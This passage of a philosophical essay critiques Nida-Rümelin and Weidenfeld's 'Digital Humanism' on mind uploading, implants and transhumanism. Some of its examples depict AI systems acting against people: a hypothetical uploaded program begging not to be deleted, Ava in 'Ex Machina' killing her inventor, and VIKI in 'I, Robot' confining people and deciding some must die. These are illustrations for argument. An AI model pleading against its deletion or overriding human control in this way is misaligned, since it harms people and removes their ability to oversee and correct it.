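Some of their evidence is also weak or out of date. They write that software fails image tests that any child can pass, and that people are far better at recognizing facial expressions. Yet they also say that a program which translates a sentence correctly still does not understand it. If so, a program's failure at a task is only weak evidence that it lacks understanding. The claim about image tests no longer holds either, since Plesner and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, used software that solved Google's tests every time. The arguments about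 pain, qualia and symbols do not depend on these examples.

### Testimony and rights

Anna's program might say that it is afraid and beg the clinic not to delete it. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would probably not count this as evidence that it has feelings. They warn that people deceive themselves when they build machines to simulate emotions and then explain the machines' behaviour by attributing emotions to them. In *Ex Machina*, a programmer makes this mistake with the robot Ava, who has learned to imitate human expressions from data that her inventor took from phones worldwide. The warning also applies to chatbots, because they learn from human writing how people talk about feelings. It applies less well to Anna's program, which nobody would have trained to talk about feelings. If the scan was accurate, the program would talk about them because it has the same organization as Anna's brain.

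The authors accept behaviour as evidence against a mind. In the film *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava kills her inventor and leaves the programmer to starve, and they take her lack of scruples as proof that she is not conscious. But some human murderers also lack scruples, and they are conscious.

They also argue that if software were conscious, people would have to regulate its use immediately and grant it human rights. Killing it, even painlessly, would be forbidden, and so would manipulating it, because manipulation treats a rational being as a mere instrument. The clinic could therefore not delete Anna's program or edit its memories. In the afterword, they argue against strong AI on the grounds that such duties would hold back technical progress. But the effect of these duties on technical progress has no bearing on whether the program can suffer.

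### Two copies of one person

The clinic could also run Anna's program on two computers. Both copies would claim to be Anna, but they cannot both be right, because Anna was one person. There is no reason to favor either copy. In the 1950s Bernard Williams used a similar case to argue that having someone's character and memories is not enough to be that person. This objection holds even if both copies are conscious, so it does not depend on Searle or Gödel. Gasser (2020) also asks what problems of identity uploading would raise, and criticizes the idea of uploading for relying on a contested theory of mind.

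The problem is even clearer if the clinic can scan Anna without harming her. She could then meet her copy, and she would hardly agree to die just because the copy would live on. Nida-Rümelin holds that each person is the author of one life. It follows that two conscious copies would each begin a life of their own, even though both remembered Anna's.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepted that a person with two equally good successors is identical with neither, but he denied that this matters much. He argued that people should care instead about whether their memories, intentions and character continue, and Anna's would continue in both copies. This view is hard to reconcile with Nida-Rümelin's emphasis on responsibility. If Anna had promised to look after her mother, both copies would remember the promise, and it is unclear which of them would have to keep it.

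Gradual replacement avoids this problem as long as nobody makes a second copy. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers considers it the safest form of uploading because a single stream of consciousness could continue from the first chip to the last.

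## Merging with machines and optimizing the human being

Many people already live with devices in their bodies, and a few have devices in their brains. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept that cyborgs, mixtures of human and machine, have in a sense existed for a long time. They therefore need a reason to welcome some of these mixtures and reject others. In their chapter on transhumanism, they base this distinction on how a device affects its user's capacity to decide and on the natural limits of human life.

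### From glasses to brain implants

Nida-Rümelin's critique begins with glasses, hearing aids and artificial legs, which hardly anyone finds troubling. It then moves on to implanted microchips that start a car or open the front door, lenses that overlay information from the internet on the wearer's view, and chips that let people hear colours. One company already sells implants by post. The critique leaves open whether people will get as used to all this as they did to glasses.

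They become more wary once a device acts on the brain. They call attempts to improve the brain neuroenhancement. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has studied for years how far electric shocks to certain brain regions can sharpen attention, suppress fatigue and influence moral behaviour. A brain-computer interface, by contrast, connects brain processes with software. In trials they mention, a person in a magnetic resonance scanner imagined moving, and a robot carried out the movement.

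The authors hope that such interfaces will let paralysed people move again, but they worry that someone might manipulate the user's brain or that the user might lose control over impulses. They also fear that a soldier who identifies with a strong robotic body might become sadistic, as students did when they played guards in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. The experiment is weak support for this fear, because nobody in it had an artificial body and the experimenters had coached the guards, as Thibault Le Texier showed from the archives in 2019.

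The authors also report the fear that society will split between those who can afford enhancement and those who cannot. Sorgner responds to the charge of injustice in his chapter for Vogt and Frankenreiter's *Mensch werden* (2024), a volume on Christian humanism. He wants the state to collect everyone's digital data, sell it to companies in anonymized form, and spend the profit on public health insurance. This could pay for much medical care, but it would not determine who gets the enhancements that no insurance covers. It would also give the state a file on every citizen. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could hardly accept the proposal, because they defend people's right to control information about themselves.

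### *RoboCop* and the test of authorship

In the 2014 film *RoboCop*, a car bomb destroys most of the body of a policeman called Alex. The company OmniCorp pays for an operation that puts what is left of him into a robotic suit, because its chief executive wants a likeable cyborg to win over a public that distrusts armed robots. In combat, Alex is slower than a robot because he first considers whether it is right to shoot. His doctor then adds a visor that comes down in a fight and gives the machine control of his body, while a chip in his brain makes him believe he is still making the decisions.

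Nida-Rümelin concludes from the film that the human ends where the robot begins. But the harm to Alex comes mainly from the visor and the chip. The suit alone does him little harm, since it lets him walk and he still decides what to do as long as the visor is up.

Elsewhere, the book says that digital technology should expand human authorship. Together with the film, this suggests a test that the book does not state, which is whether a device extends its user's authorship or replaces it. Nida-Rümelin's chapter in Vogt and Frankenreiter's volume helps make the test precise. He calls people free in what they do if nothing other than their own reasons fully determines their actions. By that definition, a device extends authorship if it helps people carry out what they have decided for their own reasons, and replaces it if it settles the action regardless of those reasons.

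Alex cannot apply the test to himself, because he would sincerely report that he had decided to shoot. An outsider could ask what would have happened if Alex had seen a good reason not to shoot, and the answer is that the machine would have fired anyway.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of case in which that question is misleading. In such a case, the chip would do nothing unless Alex were about to spare a suspect. Alex decides by himself to shoot, so the chip stays idle. He could not have done otherwise, yet the decision was his, and most people would hold him responsible. This is awkward for Nida-Rümelin, who follows Peter Strawson in saying that people can hold one another responsible only if they assume that the other could have acted differently. His definition of freedom fits the case better, because Alex's own reasons did produce the shot. The test should therefore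 be what actually produced the action.

Even an idle chip would leave Alex at OmniCorp's mercy, since the company could change its settings at any time. The authors contrast him with Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, who owns his company and programs his own suit.

People can also hand over a single decision without giving up control of their lives. A driver whose car brakes automatically has agreed to this in advance, for reasons she understands. A soldier might agree to wear the visor in the same way. He would have chosen to wear it, but not to fire any particular shot. That hardly matters with braking, but it does with killing, because nobody would consider whether this particular person should die.

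### An implant in use

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and by September 2025 twelve people had one. The implant reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and software uses them to move a computer cursor. One user is Brad Smith, an American with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He can no longer speak, but in 2025 he edited a video with the implant and narrated it with an artificial copy of his former voice.

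This clearly extends his authorship, since he decides what the cursor does. Antonio Regalado described a harder case in *MIT Technology Review* in May 2025. To keep up in conversation, Smith used an app in which the chatbot Grok suggests replies and he picks one. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the suggestion to give her a bouquet of carrots. He selected the joke but did not think of it, and unlike Alex, he knew this.

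Someone who chooses among suggestions still weighs reasons, as someone choosing a greetings card does. But Smith would be less the author of his replies if he habitually took the first suggestion because writing his own took too long. Alex's doctor added the visor for the same reason, to save time. The doubtful part of Smith's equipment is outside his head, and a healthy person who accepts the replies suggested by a phone has the same problem. Whether a device is inside the body seems to matter less than the authors' progression from glasses to brain chips implies.

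Their worry about corporate control does apply to implants in particular, because users cannot easily switch suppliers. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants after running into financial trouble, even though more than 350 blind people had them.

Neuralink's device reads from the brain, whereas deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, sends current into it. In a Dutch case that the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004, stimulation made a patient manic, and medication did not help. Without stimulation, he could not leave his bed. The doctors switched the stimulator off so that he could decide with a clear mind, and he chose to resume stimulation and live in a psychiatric ward. The test does not clearly settle this case, because he was the author of the choice but it left him less able to make later ones.

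In Vogt and Frankenreiter's volume, the theologian Markus Vogt sees the artificial cheerfulness produced by mood-lifting drugs as a kind of self-deception, because it has nothing to do with perceiving that things are going well. Nida-Rümelin also thinks people should give up feelings that no reasons support. But depression can stop people from responding to good news. A drug that restores this response extends their authorship, while one that kept them cheerful at a friend's funeral would replace part of it.

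### Pico, Aristotle and Nietzsche

The authorship test does not rule out a much longer life or a far better memory. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue against both by drawing on the history of humanism. The Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola praised human creativity and freedom as divine abilities. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld share his admiration but insist that natural conditions limit human self-development. They also appeal to Aristotle, who saw virtue as a mean between extremes. They write that transhumanists extend self-determination "beyond all boundaries", and they see a precursor in Nietzsche and his Übermensch, a superior human being who need not consider anyone else.

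Transhumanists also appeal to Pico. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom quotes a passage from Pico's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) in which God tells Adam that fixed laws bind all other creatures, but that Adam will set the limits of his own nature. Rosenkranzová argues in *Dignity and Freedom in Humanism, Transhumanism and Posthumanism* (2025) that transhumanists have misinterpreted Pico. There is a good case for her view, because although Pico's Adam can sink to the level of the animals or rise to that of the angels, he rises through moral discipline, philosophy and theology. Pico did not consider whether people should rebuild their bodies, so quoting him cannot settle that question for either side.

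Aristotle's doctrine of the mean is not much more useful. It concerns feelings and actions. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. It does not follow that a good lifespan lies between a short one and a very long one. Aristotle also thought that the mean depends on the person, and pointed out that a portion of food too small for the wrestler Milo would be too large for a beginner. A person with an enhanced body might therefore have a different mean. The doctrine does count against always wanting more of everything, but people can make that mistake without any technology.

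Transhumanists disagree about Nietzsche. Bostrom thinks that Nietzsche had personal growth in mind rather than technology. Sorgner considers himself a Nietzschean, but his conclusions hardly fit the ruthless figure in *Digital Humanism*. According to Nyholm, in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Sorgner draws on John Stuart Mill as well as Nietzsche, rejects universally valid moral principles and believes that a good life can take many forms. On this view, nobody should stop people from using technology to pursue one. Sorgner (2016), in *New Transhumanism Book by Stefan L. Sorgner To Be Printed*, calls his transhumanism "weak", partly because it stresses procreative autonomy over procreative beneficence, meaning that parents may decide about reproductive technology for themselves and have no duty to produce the best possible child.

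If no moral principle is universally valid, as this position holds, it is unclear why everyone ought to have the freedom that Sorgner demands. Vogt accuses him of contradicting himself in the name of liberalism. Sorgner also writes in Vogt and Frankenreiter's volume that playing "genetic roulette" has no moral merit and that active intervention is the appropriate response. That sounds like advice to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with his pluralism.

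### The case against optimization

*Digital Humanism* contains another argument that might apply to enhancement. Its target is the rule that one should always choose the action with the highest expected value. To calculate this value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In the film *I, Robot*, the central computer VIKI follows such a rule. It has robots confine people to their homes and concludes that some must die so that humanity survives. The authors object to any ethics that judges decisions only by their consequences. A judge may not convict an innocent person, even if this would deter many crimes. Nobody may take another person's property just because someone poorer would gain more from it. As in the case of the motorcyclist and the organs, they appeal to what Rawls called the separateness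 of persons.

They direct this argument at utilitarian ethics and programmed decisions. To use it against enhancement, a critic would have to add the premises that enhancing people means maximizing some value, such as performance, and that some people bear the burdens of what others gain.

Suppose an implant has a 90 percent chance of improving a life by 10 units and a 10 percent chance of making it worse by 50. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If a woman chooses the implant for herself, she weighs gains and losses within her own life, which the authors expressly allow. Their example is someone who starts a degree while working and accepts two years of hardship for later benefits.

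Now suppose that an army puts the implant into a hundred soldiers without asking them. About ninety soldiers gain 10 units each and ten lose 50 each, for a total gain of 400. The average gain is still 4, but ten people are now made worse off to improve the lives of ninety others. The second premise therefore holds for the soldiers but not for the woman. The argument also applies to utilitarian transhumanists who would make enhancement a duty because it raises humanity's total welfare.

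The line between choice and compulsion is less clear when people compete. If most applicants for a job take a drug that sharpens attention, the others may feel they have to take it too. Once everyone takes it, nobody has an advantage and everyone risks the side effects. This argument supports rules like those against doping in sport, but it does not depend on the separateness of persons.

Optimization could also threaten someone who freely chose a device. The authors point out that the engineer of an "intelligent" system can adjust its values and probabilities. An implant that constantly regulated its user's mood might contain such settings, and its manufacturer might control them. The user would then no longer make many of the trade-offs in her own life. This objection is serious, but it comes from the authorship test, not from the argument against utilitarianism.

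Parents who alter a child's genes also choose for someone else. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas argues that people whose parents designed some of their traits may be unable to see themselves as the undivided authors of their own lives, or as their parents' equals. He accepts genetic treatment of serious diseases because the child would presumably agree to it. His concern with authorship resembles Nida-Rümelin's, but it does not apply to adults who enhance themselves. Sorgner replies that parents shape their children through education too. Habermas holds that children can later challenge their upbringing but not a genetic programme.

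### Human nature as an argument

The authors could still try to defend natural limits by accepting therapy and rejecting enhancement. In Vogt's example, a hearing aid that makes a damaged ear work normally is therapy, while one that picks up frequencies no healthy ear can hear goes beyond therapy. Vogt finds the boundary partly fluid, and Herzberg and Watzka (2020), in *Transhumanismus*, count it among the distinctions that transhumanism challenges. Vaccination illustrates the difficulty, since it gives healthy people a resistance they would otherwise lack, yet few humanists object to it.

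Sorgner goes further and argues that humans have always been cyborgs. The word comes from the Greek for "steersman", and in his view parents steer a child's development by teaching it language, which he calls an upgrade. Vogt replies that a cyborg is normally a mixture of organism and machine, so language does not make anyone a cyborg. Even if Sorgner is right, that does not make all upgrades equally good, because language makes deliberation possible, whereas the chip in Alex's head bypasses it.

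Nida-Rümelin and Sorgner seem never to have debated these questions in print. They could have debated them in person at a conference in Munich in November 2022, but according to zur debatte's *Mensch werden* (2023), Nida-Rümelin missed it because he had to be in Berlin for the new Humanistic University, and Vogt answered Sorgner instead. Their chapters are adjacent in the volume that followed, but neither cites the other.

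Yet both chapters criticize arguments from human nature. Nida-Rümelin recalls that when West Germany's constitution was being drafted in 1948 and 1949, prominent politicians opposed equal rights for women as contrary to the natural order of the sexes. Conservatives still condemn homosexuality as unnatural. He calls such arguments "crypto-normative" because they present a value judgement as a fact about human beings. Sorgner similarly criticizes the idea that people should use their bodies only as nature supposedly intended.

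This criticism also counts against *Digital Humanism*. If it is wrong to reject homosexuality as unnatural, then exceeding natural limits is not a sufficient reason to reject a 250-year life. Nida-Rümelin would have to say explicitly what makes the limit valuable. He holds that what matters in human beings is rationality, freedom and responsibility, and none of these obviously requires a short life or an unaltered body. By that standard, an enhancement that leaves all three intact is acceptable.

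Critical posthumanists object more fundamentally that humanism puts human beings at the centre without good reason. In Sorgner's account, humanists separated an immaterial reason from the material body and then ranked men above women and humans above animals. He traces this back to Plato's allegory of the cave and blames its imagery of light and darkness for racism. Vogt finds this implausible and points out that the separation of mind and body belongs to only one kind of humanism. In *Transhumanism According to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, Balistreri (2021) writes that both posthumanists and transhumanists hold that humans are not ontologically distinct from other living beings.

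Nida-Rümelin can answer part of this charge. If the capacity to weigh reasons is what matters, an ape or a machine that had it would matter in the same way, so he is not simply favouring his own species. But some human beings lack this capacity. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves write that a newborn child probably has no beliefs or intentions, and people with severe dementia may no longer be able to deliberate. A humanist could protect them because they can suffer, but many animals can suffer too and so have a similar claim.
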